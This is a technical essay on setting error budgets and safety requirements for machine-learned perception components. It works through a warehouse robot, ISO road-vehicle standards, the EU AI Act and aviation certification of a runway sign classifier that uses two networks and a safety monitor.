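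At 20 encounters an hour, one robot needs 30,000 hours to complete the test, or almost three and a half years of continuous operation. If it misses a single obstacle during the test, the number of encounters required rises from 600,000 to about 950,000. The tighter limit for sensors with a shared weakness requires 6 million encounters without a miss.

A network that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 600,000 encounters without a miss. To have an even chance of passing, a network must miss no more than about 1.2 obstacles per million, less than a quarter of the rate the hazard analysis allows.

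Without the tree, the team would have to test the whole robot for about 3 million hours without a collision. The tree reduces this work by 99% only if the team already has evidence that the backup fails in only 1 of 100 misses. To support that claim with the same confidence, the team needs about 300 independent cases in which the network missed an obstacle and the backup caught it. A network with 5 misses per million encounters would take 60 million encounters to produce them, which is again about 3 million hours.

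The team therefore has to create the misses itself, preferably by testing the backup on the kinds of people and objects that earlier versions of the network missed. The team would still have to argue that the final network misses the same kinds. Switching off the camera would be easiest, but the backup would then mostly face people the camera would have seen, so the test would not expose a weakness that the two share.

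A team can do this arithmetic before it trains a network or collects any images. It could see that a backup failing in 1 of 1,000 misses would reduce the proof required from 30,000 hours to 3,000, and might decide to spend its money on the second sensor. Fencing off part of the route would reduce the number of encounters and so relax the limit on misses. It would not shorten a field test, however, because the robot would also take longer to collect evidence.

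Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) combines operational data with what engineers already know from developing and checking the network. It uses Bayesian statistics, which update an earlier belief with new data. Because the earlier knowledge is only partial, the method takes the worst prediction consistent with it. A regulator who doubts the earlier evidence would still want the long test.

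### Reliability over the inputs expected in operation

Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network repeats its errors, so its failure probability depends on how often it receives inputs that it gets wrong. Dong and colleagues similarly define reliability as the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input from the operational profile, which records how often each condition in the operating domain occurs.

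If engineers divide the possible inputs into small groups, or cells, the overall error probability λ is a weighted sum:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + …

Here Op₁ is the share of operational inputs in the first cell, and λ₁ is the network's error probability within that cell. As an example with two large groups, suppose a network misses one in a million standing people and one in 1,000 crouching people, and one encounter in 1,000 is with someone crouching. Then λ is about 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001, or 2 per million, well within the limit of 5. But the miss rate for crouching people is 200 times the limit, so they need a limit of their own.

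Dong and colleagues count only the errors that matter for safety. They count each object once, in the first image where it is large enough to classify, because consecutive images are nearly identical and don't provide independent evidence. Counting this way fits an error budget per encounter better than SMIRK's limits per image did. A robot must also locate the object, report it in time and keep track of it, but Dong and colleagues leave reliability measures for those three functions to future work.

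The method estimates λ by testing many small variations of each recorded example. It divides the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in one should have the same correct label, estimates how often operation will produce inputs in each cell (the operational profile), and tests the network for errors on inputs sampled from the cells. Images have far too many possible cells for this, so the method compresses each image into a few numbers to estimate the profile, then tests small variations of a random selection of recorded images.

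### What the estimates leave out

On three artificial datasets, in which each input is just a point in a square, the published results look too favourable:

| Dataset | Errors on test data | Upper bound on λ (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.53% |

If the test data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, the error rate on them is already an estimate of λ. Yet for the sparse data, the method's upper bound is almost ten times lower than that rate, probably because of how the method treats cells that contain no recorded data. The correct label in these cells is unknown, so Dong and colleagues take the network's own majority answer as correct. If the network gets nearly everything in such a cell wrong, the method counts the cell as almost free of errors. This would also explain why the gap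 is widest for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions. A safety engineer has reason to expect such regions, since a network trained on few examples of crouching people may miss nearly everyone who crouches. With images, the method tests only around recorded images, which avoids guessing labels for empty cells but leaves unrecorded situations out of the estimate.

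The variations cause a different difficulty, because they can give the network with fewer test errors a higher λ. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an ordinary network got 8.5% of the test images wrong, but Dong and colleagues estimated its λ at 31.5% because it often failed on slightly altered versions of the photographs. They trained a second network on images altered to fool it. Its test errors rose to 16.3%, while its estimated λ fell to 9.7%. The right choice between the two depends on whether the robot's camera will produce alterations like those in the test, and the method assumes that all small alterations within a cell are equally likely.

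Dong and colleagues saw the opposite danger on a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, which had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. The same kind of training reduced the network's average precision (a score for finding and labelling objects, where 1 is perfect) from 0.99 to 0.80 on test data. For the one-way sign, it fell from 0.99 to 0.52. They warn that a network that loses too much ordinary accuracy can become less reliable even if it copes better with altered images. They estimate λ for both robots, but they had no system-level target and so no limit to compare the estimates with.

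### When the profile, the independence or the tree is wrong

Developers often deliberately collect similar numbers of training examples for each kind of object, so the data do not show how often the robot will meet each kind. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile while the robot is in use. The update matters because a change of surroundings can push the robot over its error budget even if the network stays the same. In the example above, if a warehouse reorganises its lower shelves and the share of encounters that involve crouching people increases from one in 1,000 to one in 100, λ increases from 2 to 11 per million, more than twice the limit.

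Independence between encounters is also doubtful. A robot in a building with 30 employees can complete 600,000 encounters with only those 30 people. If it has never missed any of them, that is good evidence that it will detect them in their usual clothes, but much weaker evidence that it will detect a visitor. Dong and colleagues also assume independence when they combine the estimates from different cells, and they concede that this is hard to justify in practice. If the errors in neighbouring cells tend to rise and fall together, the calculated bound understates the true uncertainty.

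Finally, a fault tree contains only the events someone put in it. Dong and colleagues print part of their tree and leave it to others to develop the argument that it is complete. HAZOP assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the design intent, but the Cruise car pulled over as its designers intended. A team would have found that hazard only if a guide word had led them to ask when pulling over is wrong.

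A cause left out of the fault tree can push the collision rate far above the target, however carefully the rest of the tree is calculated. Suppose the robot in the worked example sometimes meets a person who steps out from behind a rack, too close for it to stop, and this causes one collision every 100,000 hours. That is ten collisions per million hours, when the agreed limit is one. Even a network that detected every person would not prevent these collisions, so the robot would have to slow down near the racks.

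## Road-vehicle standards and the EU AI Act: what they require before training

The Liverpool researchers had too little accident data to set a target for their error budget. Carmakers at least share a procedure for rating hazards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011 as part of ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO has since added ISO 21448, which covers functions that cause harm even though nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers learned components. A team that follows all three will have documented most of the steps linking hazards to data requirements before it trains the model. The EU's AI Act is legally binding but specifies little about the order in which a team must do this work.

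### How ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event

Analysts assign the rating during the concept phase, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) divides into defining the system, analysing its hazards and risks, and planning how to control them. They pair a possible malfunction, such as unwanted steering, with a driving situation, such as a wet motorway. They then rate this combination, called a hazardous event, on three scales. The class descriptions follow Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*.

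| Factor | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure to the driving situation | E0: incredible | E4: high probability |
| Controllability by the people involved | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |

A lookup table converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. If none of the classes is 0, adding their digits gives the same result: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower sum is QM ("quality management"), which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

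Each hazard leads to a safety goal, ISO's term for a system safety requirement for the whole vehicle, and the goal inherits the hazard's level. A higher level requires more rigorous design and testing, but the level does not specify how many pedestrians a network may miss.

*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) gives the example of a driver leaving a motorway on a tightly curved exit with adaptive cruise control on. Because of the front radar's limits, the car may not slow down enough and may hit the car in front. Severity is S3 and exposure is E2. Controllability is C0 or C1, because the standard treats the loss of a driver-assistance function as easy to handle. Even with C1, the three numbers add up to only 6, so a potentially fatal hazard is rated QM.

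The worst driving situation determines the final rating, so considering another situation might raise it. Van Eikema Hommes questions what evidence shows that drivers can take over so easily, given that pilots have had difficulty sharing control with automation. If drivers could hardly ever react in time (C3), the total would be 8 and the hazard would be ASIL B. Van Eikema Hommes considers it most cautious to use severity alone when analysts have no sound statistics for exposure and controllability, though some in the industry object to the cost.

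Uber's crash in Tempe supports these doubts about controllability. Analysts cannot count on a driver at all in a driverless taxi.

### Harm without a malfunction

In the cruise-control example, the radar works as designed but cannot cope with the curve. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it has no faults. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, therefore left perception failures and poor lighting out of its ISO 26262-based study of automated lane centring unless an electronic malfunction was responsible. This excludes most of what can go wrong with a camera that uses a neural network, because the network may miss a pedestrian at dusk while running exactly the calculation its developers installed.

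ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses these cases. Its central concept is functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or in the system's performance. A specification is insufficient if, for example, it omits an uncommon road sign that the car will encounter. Uber's failure to assign a goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks would also qualify. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's limited range.

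An insufficiency causes unsafe behavior only when a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The insufficiency is the classifier's inaccuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstances led to the error. Analysts who identify such circumstances early can tell the data team which images to collect.

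ISO also includes foreseeable misuse. Suppose a motorway assistant requires the driver to watch the road and uses a camera to check that he does. In ISO's account, an accident requires an inattentive driver, a condition that makes the car steer wrongly, and a condition that stops the camera from detecting his inattention. These factors may not be independent, because low sun could dazzle the forward camera and also make the driver put on sunglasses that hide his eyes.

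Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied an earlier version of the standard to a system that drives on motorways and needs a person ready to take over. They identified four hazards:

- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes lanes into an occupied space.
- It stops partway through a lane change.
- It interferes with a more important safety system.

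Becker and colleagues then searched for triggering events in each sensor and algorithm, and in how the driver notices, judges and responds to a problem. Their remedies included restricting where the system may operate and improving its sensors and software.

ISO sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, a manufacturer has to show that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown unsafe ones. The manufacturer also needs an acceptance criterion, such as an accident rate per kilometre based on traffic statistics. Unlike an ASIL, this criterion can supply the top-level number for an error budget.

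### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before it has a full standard. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a network that finds traffic signs in a self-driving car's video. Hawkins wrote the use case for BSI, the British standards body. He also led the writing of the AMLAS guidance, so its method and the use case's have much in common.

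The component team receives a description of the vehicle, its operating domain and the results of safety analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For stop signs, the vehicle's engineers derive the requirements in four steps:

1. They set a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. They divide it by the number of stop signs the car should meet in that distance, which gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign.
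3. They use the camera's frame rate and the rules of the decision software to work out in how many frames the network must detect the sign.
4. They use the car's top speed and its worst-case braking to work out how far away detection must begin.

From this analysis, Hawkins requires the network to detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. But he does not give the permissible number of misses or the top speed, so a reader cannot check the 95% or the 80 metres. If the car takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at a comfortable 3 m/s², it can stop within 80 metres from about 40 mph, but it needs about 160 metres from 60 mph.

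Another requirement concerns false detections, which can lead to rear-end collisions. Where there is no sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that false detections may occur in at most 1% of frames, or that the network must not report a nonexistent sign with more than 99% confidence. The second reading would allow any number of false detections at 98% confidence.

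### From stop signs to training images

Hawkins combines the three requirements into one ML safety requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects missed signs, false alarms and how well the network's boxes fit the signs. He says somebody must justify why 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, but he doesn't do so himself. The AMLAS guidance had warned against relying on a single measure.

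The 1.2-metre limit is particularly hard to express this way because the score measures how much the network's box overlaps the true box in the image, not distance along the road. At 80 metres, 1.2 metres is an error of 1.5%. If the car judges a sign's distance only from its apparent size, a centred box must overlap the true one by about 97% to stay within that error. SMIRK's team accepted 50%. By the same calculation, a centred box with that overlap could put the sign more than 30 metres too far away.

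A second ML safety requirement applies the 0.90 target across a range of conditions, and Hawkins then uses those conditions to specify the data. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign have three each, giving 1,728 combinations. One data requirement is to have samples of every viable combination.

Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Covering each combination once for each type would take more than 74,000 images. Many combinations are probably not viable, and a team could decide which of the rest matter most by asking where a missed sign would cause a crash.

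The images also come from Germany, although the car is for British roads. When the team checks them against the data requirements, it finds that it has to remove some foreign signs and generate artificial images of heavy rain. The table lists what the team has at each stage of the example.

| Before the team starts to | It needs |
|---|---|
| Write requirements for the AI system | The vehicle's architecture, its operating domain and the allocated safety requirements |
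| Write requirements for the model | A definition of the possible inputs, the AI safety requirements and any insufficiencies already known |
| Prepare the data | The ML safety requirements, a plan for managing the data, and data requirements linked to the safety requirements |
| Train the model | Separate development, internal test and verification sets, and a safety analysis of the data |

Under ISO/PAS 8800, every AI safety requirement must trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. The sequence is not rigid, and teams revise earlier documents as they learn more. Some of the training predates the project, because Hawkins starts from a network trained for a self-driving truck, whose surroundings he considers similar enough to the car's. Nobody chose that network's original data with the car's hazards in mind, so the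 team relies on its tests to reveal any inherited weakness.

The component team must also report back to the vehicle team if the AI system misses a requirement or meets it only in some conditions. In Hawkins's tests on artificially altered images, the chosen network reached 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5. If the operating domain includes thicker fog, the vehicle team could add a safeguard or stop the car from driving in that fog.

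UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, organises the evidence as a safety case. Its requirements for machine learning include acceptable data for training and testing, and robustness when the data vary, according to *The ML FMEA* by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025). They complain that neither UL 4600 nor the ISO documents prescribe specific techniques for making the whole development process rigorous.

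Their own proposal applies FMEA to that process, starting with the request for data. The first failure they list is a request that omits data the model needs, and the remedy is a clear definition of the problem. Their template does not produce that definition, so for a safety function, the team would have to get it from the hazard analysis.

### A separate target for each scenario

Hawkins applies the same 0.90 target to every condition. The National Academies propose scenario-driven development, which would set separate targets for turning right across a crosswalk and merging onto an expressway. For each scenario, engineers would also specify how much data each learned component needs and how the data must vary.

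Engineers can choose the target by extrapolating from exploratory training. In an invented example, a detector misses 8% of people who step out between parked cars when it has 1,000 training examples, and 4% when it has 10,000. If each tenfold increase keeps halving the miss rate, reaching 2% will take 100,000 examples and 1% will take a million. The team might accept 2% and make the car drive more slowly past parked cars.

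During training, engineers can weight errors more heavily in scenarios where the harm would be worse. A separate team writes its own data requirements and tests every scenario. The National Academies also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, since close agreement among the teams would be a sign that the requirements are valid.

Each scenario's target needs its own evidence. By the 3/p rule used for the mobile robot, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. A catalogue of 200 scenarios would need about 60,000 encounters, or 600,000 if the limit were 0.1%. Test drives would quickly supply the common scenarios, but the team would have to stage or simulate many of the rare ones. The National Academies describe the approach as promising, but it is much more demanding than testing on one large sample.

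### What Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and medical devices. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when used for its intended purpose. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, take measures against these risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must continue this work throughout the system's life.

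The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It includes the context and conditions of use, so it plays a similar role to the operating domain. Under Article 10, the training data must suit the intended purpose.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, reports that the amendment postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 9 imposes no duty on providers until the first of those dates. Even then, it mostly won't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle legislation that must take the Act's requirements into account.

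Article 9 covers some harms that a conventional hazard analysis might leave out, such as discrimination against job applicants. It is narrower in other respects. An engineer using ISO 26262 starts with what the vehicle might do, while a provider under the Act starts with the AI system and its intended purpose. Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. The warehouse team's best remedy might be a fence, for example, but the supplier of an AI system has no power to build one.

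The Act does not prescribe a method of hazard analysis, a rating scale or a way to divide requirements among components. It also does not require the analysis to come before training. Providers must define their metrics and thresholds before testing, and must test before selling the system, but a company could apparently train a model before analyzing its hazards and still comply. But Article 9 puts removing or reducing risks through design ahead of controlling the ones that remain, which gives providers a reason to start the analysis early.

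### Can anyone list the hazards of an open world?

Even within its operating domain, a car will meet things its designers have never seen, so an analysis written before training is bound to miss some scenarios. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unknown dangerous situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million kilometres on average. The car would then meet a dangerous situation about every 10,000 kilometres. A million kilometres of test driving would reveal about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. If engineers fixed all 95, a dangerous situation would still occur about every 11,000 kilometres.

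Hazards are far fewer than scenarios. Becker and colleagues needed only four hazards for their motorway system, although many different events could trigger each one. A requirement based on a hazard can also cover objects that nobody has listed. In an example from the National Academies, a car that cannot identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer for a better view. If the object is new and looks capable of moving, the car should keep well away from it. The designers do not need to know what the object is, but they need to know in advance that the perception software must be able to report "unknown".

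The National Academies also want each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. Engineers would then collect examples of the new object, retrain the component and change the car's behaviour if necessary. Until then, the car must not ignore an object just because it is unfamiliar, the way SMIRK ignored the road worker.

Novelty detectors also miss some new objects. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so the detector may not flag an object that differs in other ways. Engineers can test the detector on unusual objects held back from training, but the result is valid only if those objects are representative of the new ones that cars will encounter. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this before deployment. A manufacturer's claim that unknown dangers are rare enough therefore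 remains partly an assumption, which is why ISO 21448 also includes monitoring after the cars are on sale.

### What if there is no separate detector?

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, so it has no detector to which engineers could allocate the 95% limit for stop signs. It also does not divide neatly into sensing, planning and actuation, which ISO 21448 covers in separate clauses on testing.

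The hazard analysis does not depend on this division. ISO defines hazards and the intended functionality at the vehicle level, so driving through a stop sign is a hazard whatever software the car uses. Before training, engineers can limit the share of approaches in which the car may fail to stop before the line, and can set different limits for fog, darkness and partly hidden signs. They can also specify at this stage which recorded drives the training data must include.

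Engineers lose the ability to divide the error budget inside the network. If the network is the car's only safeguard, the car also has no backup sensor to reduce the amount of testing, as the mobile robot did, and the manufacturer has to prove directly that the whole behaviour is safe. The remedy is to add a separate emergency brake with its own sensor, like the one Uber switched off, and allocate a requirement to it.

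Failures are also harder to diagnose. If the car drives through a stop sign, the network may not have detected the sign, or it may have detected the sign but not learned to stop. Unless the team can tell which happened, it will not know whether to collect more images of stop signs or more examples of cars stopping at them.

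## A runway sign reader: how aviation sets the rigour for a learned component

Aircraft makers, like carmakers, rate each hazard and use the rating to decide how rigorously to develop the parts involved. A team from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center applied this procedure to a neural network that reads the signs beside taxiways. The system is hypothetical, but the team trained the network, tested it and compared the results with each certification objective.

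### From the aircraft's functions to an assurance level

The procedure starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft must do, such as slow down on the ground, and ask what would happen if it lost each function or performed it wrongly. They then classify each of these failure conditions by its effect. The table includes the probability targets commonly used for large airliners.

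| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Below 1 in 1,000 | D |
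| No safety effect | None | None | E |

Next, the engineers choose an architecture, then assign a design assurance level to each item of software or hardware. The order matters because if two independent items must both fail to cause the harm, each may receive a lower level than a single item would.

The level determines how rigorous the development must be. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, lists objectives for the developers, such as checking that the requirements are consistent. At higher levels, more of the objectives apply, and more of them need a checker who is independent of the developer (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*).

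An assurance level prescribes how carefully people must work on software, not how often the software may fail. Ordinary software does not fail at random, as Leveson argued, and no test could show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can count a learned component's errors, so it needs a limit on its error rate as well as an assurance level.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a network that detects runways during landing. A functional hazard assessment and a fault tree led to level C and a failure probability of one in 10,000 per approach. Level C determines which reviews and documents the developers need. The probability determines how much testing they need. The rule used for the mobile robot gives about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

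### One network at three levels

The sign reader uses a network to find signs in images from a forward-facing camera and label each one as mandatory (red, such as one marking where pilots must stop before a runway) or informational (yellow). Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the lettering. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* uses the same network for three functions.

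| Function | What a misread or missed sign could cause | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Read signs aloud to the pilot | The pilot hears the wrong message or none, but can still see the sign | D |
| Warn the pilot, then brake if he does not react | The aircraft enters a runway without a warning, or brakes for no reason | C |
| Guide an aircraft that taxis by itself | The aircraft drives onto a runway that another is using | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

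A team that trained the network before choosing its function would not know which of these levels applied or what evidence to collect during training.

Dmitriev and colleagues did no formal safety assessment in their study and assigned the levels by informal reasoning. They justified level C for the braking function partly because the pilot can switch the system off or override it. That helps when the aircraft brakes for no reason, but not when the system fails to give a warning. Pilots may also look for signs less carefully once they are used to being warned, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

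### Requirements with arbitrary numbers

Dmitriev and colleagues wrote requirements for the version that reads signs aloud, first for the whole system and then for the network. The system must recognise signs less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, in clear visibility and normal light. It must respond within half a second and identify at least 95% of signs correctly. The network receives images of 128 by 128 pixels and must recognise signs that are 10 to 30 pixels high.

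They say they chose the system's numbers arbitrarily because their subject was certification, but the numbers conflict. If the image covers 20 degrees to either side, a sign one metre tall is only about 2 pixels high at 75 metres and reaches 10 pixels at about 18 metres. The network could therefore meet its own requirement while the system failed to recognise most of the signs it was supposed to.

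When the team upgraded the system to the braking function, it specified images taken only 10 to 16 metres from the sign. Suppose the system takes half a second to respond, the pilot takes another two seconds to react, and the aircraft then brakes at 2 m/s². An aircraft that first detects the sign at 16 metres can stop before it only if it taxis at about 9 knots or less. If it detected the sign at 75 metres, it could taxi at 25 knots and still stop in time.

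The specified camera positions are also no more than 2 metres to the side of the sign's centre line. Taxiways for medium-sized airliners are about 15 metres wide, so an aircraft in the middle of one passes signs more than 7 metres to its side. A sign that far to the side and 16 metres ahead would be outside the 20-degree limit. Engineers who had started from the hazard of an aircraft rolling past a stop sign would have had to work out where the sign appears and how far ahead the system must find it.

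The measure has a similar weakness. The team calls its 95% requirement "precision", which normally means the share of reported signs that are real, but calculates the share of real signs that are detected. A network could therefore meet the requirement while reporting many signs that do not exist. These false reports would be a nuisance in the version that reads signs aloud, but they could make the braking version stop an aircraft in front of another one.

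### The data and the results

Dmitriev and colleagues found no public collection of airport sign images, so they made 500 images with the flight simulator FlightGear, using four airports and various weather conditions, and kept 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images.

The test result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test images influenced the training. The network did worse on them at first, so the team studied its failures, corrected the data, retrained the network and repeated the test until it passed. Even if the network had missed no signs in about 200 unseen images, that would only support a miss rate below roughly 1.5%.

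The pass criterion for poor visibility also depended on what the system was for. If an image showed a sign in fog or low light, the network passed if it identified the sign correctly or reported nothing. That is reasonable for a system that only reads signs aloud in clear weather, but for a system that brakes, a missed stop sign in fog may be the most dangerous case, because the pilot is likely to miss it too.

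When upgrading to level C, the team kept the functional requirements, including the 95%, so the network may miss the same share of signs under the stricter level. Suppose an aircraft approaches four runway stop signs per flight hour. A network that misses 5% of them misses one every five hours. If entering a runway without a warning is a major failure condition, it must happen less than once in 100,000 hours. The network can meet this target only if the pilot fails to stop in fewer than one of every 20,000 misses. The team did not estimate how often pilots overlook these signs.

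### Objectives that a network cannot meet

DO-178C requires developers of more critical software to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In a conventional sign reader, a reviewer could point to the lines that distinguish red signs from yellow ones. In a network, that distinction is spread over many weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace particular weights to particular functions.

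Structural coverage is the other main difficulty. Testers of ordinary software record which parts of the code their tests run. If a branch never runs, the tests may be incomplete or the code may contain an unintended function. A network performs almost the same sequence of additions and multiplications on every image, so a single image can run all the code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input did so. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network behaves on other images.

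They avoid both problems at level D by treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, the standard's term for the detailed design from which programmers write code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. The team can write the network's overall requirements in words and test against them as usual. This does not make the network easier to understand, but the standard does not require that at level D.

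A French-led group of specialists from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault examined the wider problem. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, propose no replacement for tracing or coverage. Instead, they consider which general properties a learned component should have and derive seven challenges for research:

- calculating the probability of errors
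- keeping the system safe when the component fails (resilience)
- specifying what the component must do
- obtaining good and representative data
- explaining the component's outputs
- making it robust to disturbances
- verifying it

The white paper also separates three sources of error in a trained model. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training algorithm may not find the best model for those data. Collecting more images mainly reduces the second kind of error, so a team that does this after every failure may not fix the cause.

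Delseny and colleagues concentrate on the learned component and consider the surrounding system only when discussing resilience. The sign reader's designers instead looked to the surrounding system for a way around the missing objectives.

### Adding a second network

*Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) combines changes in architecture with methods specific to machine learning. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to the braking function. Two networks process the same camera images, and a conventional program, the safety monitor, compares their results. If the results differ on the sign's type or position, the monitor marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that this arrangement lets each network meet only level D, although the system as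 a whole needs level C.

The team's requirements called for the two networks to differ in as many ways as possible:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes likely places and then examines them |
| Number of layers in its main part | 19 | 50 |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
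| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed them, and the requirements also called for different hardware and different testers. The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images.

The team then examined the 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It met 14 directly and covered four by testing the trained networks instead of the final code. It relied on the architecture for the remaining five, which included tracing the detailed design to the requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests run.

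With this architecture, the developers no longer had to show that a network contained no unintended behaviour, as long as the other network would reveal it. This argument works only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake.

### Do the two networks fail independently?

Dmitriev and colleagues took several precautions against shared errors, and they measured how much the two networks' boxes overlapped on the FlightGear test images. The average overlap was 0.66, where 1 means identical boxes, and they regard the spread of the results as consistent with the networks' different designs. They did not measure how often both networks fail on the same image, and the overlap can't substitute for that, because two networks can draw slightly different boxes around every sign they find and still miss exactly the same signs.

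Engineers could hardly have estimated from the test results how often the networks fail together. They would need many images on which at least one network fails, and each network had failed on very few.

There is good reason to expect the two networks to share failures. Both depend on one camera, so glare or a dirty lens affects them together. A sign half covered in snow is hard for any network to read. Both sets of training images also come from simulators and follow the same list of data requirements, which includes morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk, but not night. If the team kept strictly to that list, neither network was trained on images of an airport at night, and using different programming languages does not fix that gap.

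The monitor's design matters as much as independence. The table compares three arrangements for hypothetical networks whose errors are assumed to be independent. Each network misses 1% of stop signs and falsely reports a stop sign in 0.1% of images without one.

| Arrangement | Stop signs with no valid warning | Images with a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1% | 0.1% |
| Warn only if both networks report a sign | 2% | 0.0001% |
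| Warn if either network reports a sign | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The team's monitor corresponds to the second row. It almost eliminates false warnings but doubles the share of signs for which the pilot gets no valid warning. In nearly all of those cases, the networks disagree, so the monitor can at least flag the system as unreliable at that moment. Both networks miss the sign in only 0.01% of cases, and the system then gives no indication of trouble.

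Dmitriev and colleagues do not specify what the aircraft should do when the output is invalid. They set the monitor's threshold at an overlap of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. If entering a runway is the more serious hazard, the third row may be better, though pilots would have to accept more needless warnings. A hazard assessment would have given them a reason to prefer one kind of failure over the other.

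Now suppose the second network also misses half of the signs that the first one misses. Each network still misses 1% of signs, but the share that both miss rises from 0.01% to 0.5%, which is 50 times as high. The third arrangement then only halves the miss rate of a single network, even though it uses two.

The team could test for this as with the mobile robot's backup, by running one network on images that the other gets wrong, perhaps of worn signs or wet tarmac at night. An ordinary program might be a more useful backup than a second network. It could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the airport and warn the pilot before the aircraft reaches a runway. The program would have its own errors, such as errors from an outdated map, but fog and dirty lenses would not affect it.

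### European rules in 2026

Europe's proposed rules for learned components in aviation were still drafts in autumn 2026. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes it as a response to the section of the AI Act on requirements for high-risk systems, which includes Article 9.

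The public comment period closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also issued a new draft of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper, in June 2026 and opened it for ten weeks of consultation. The earlier version covered systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The draft adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

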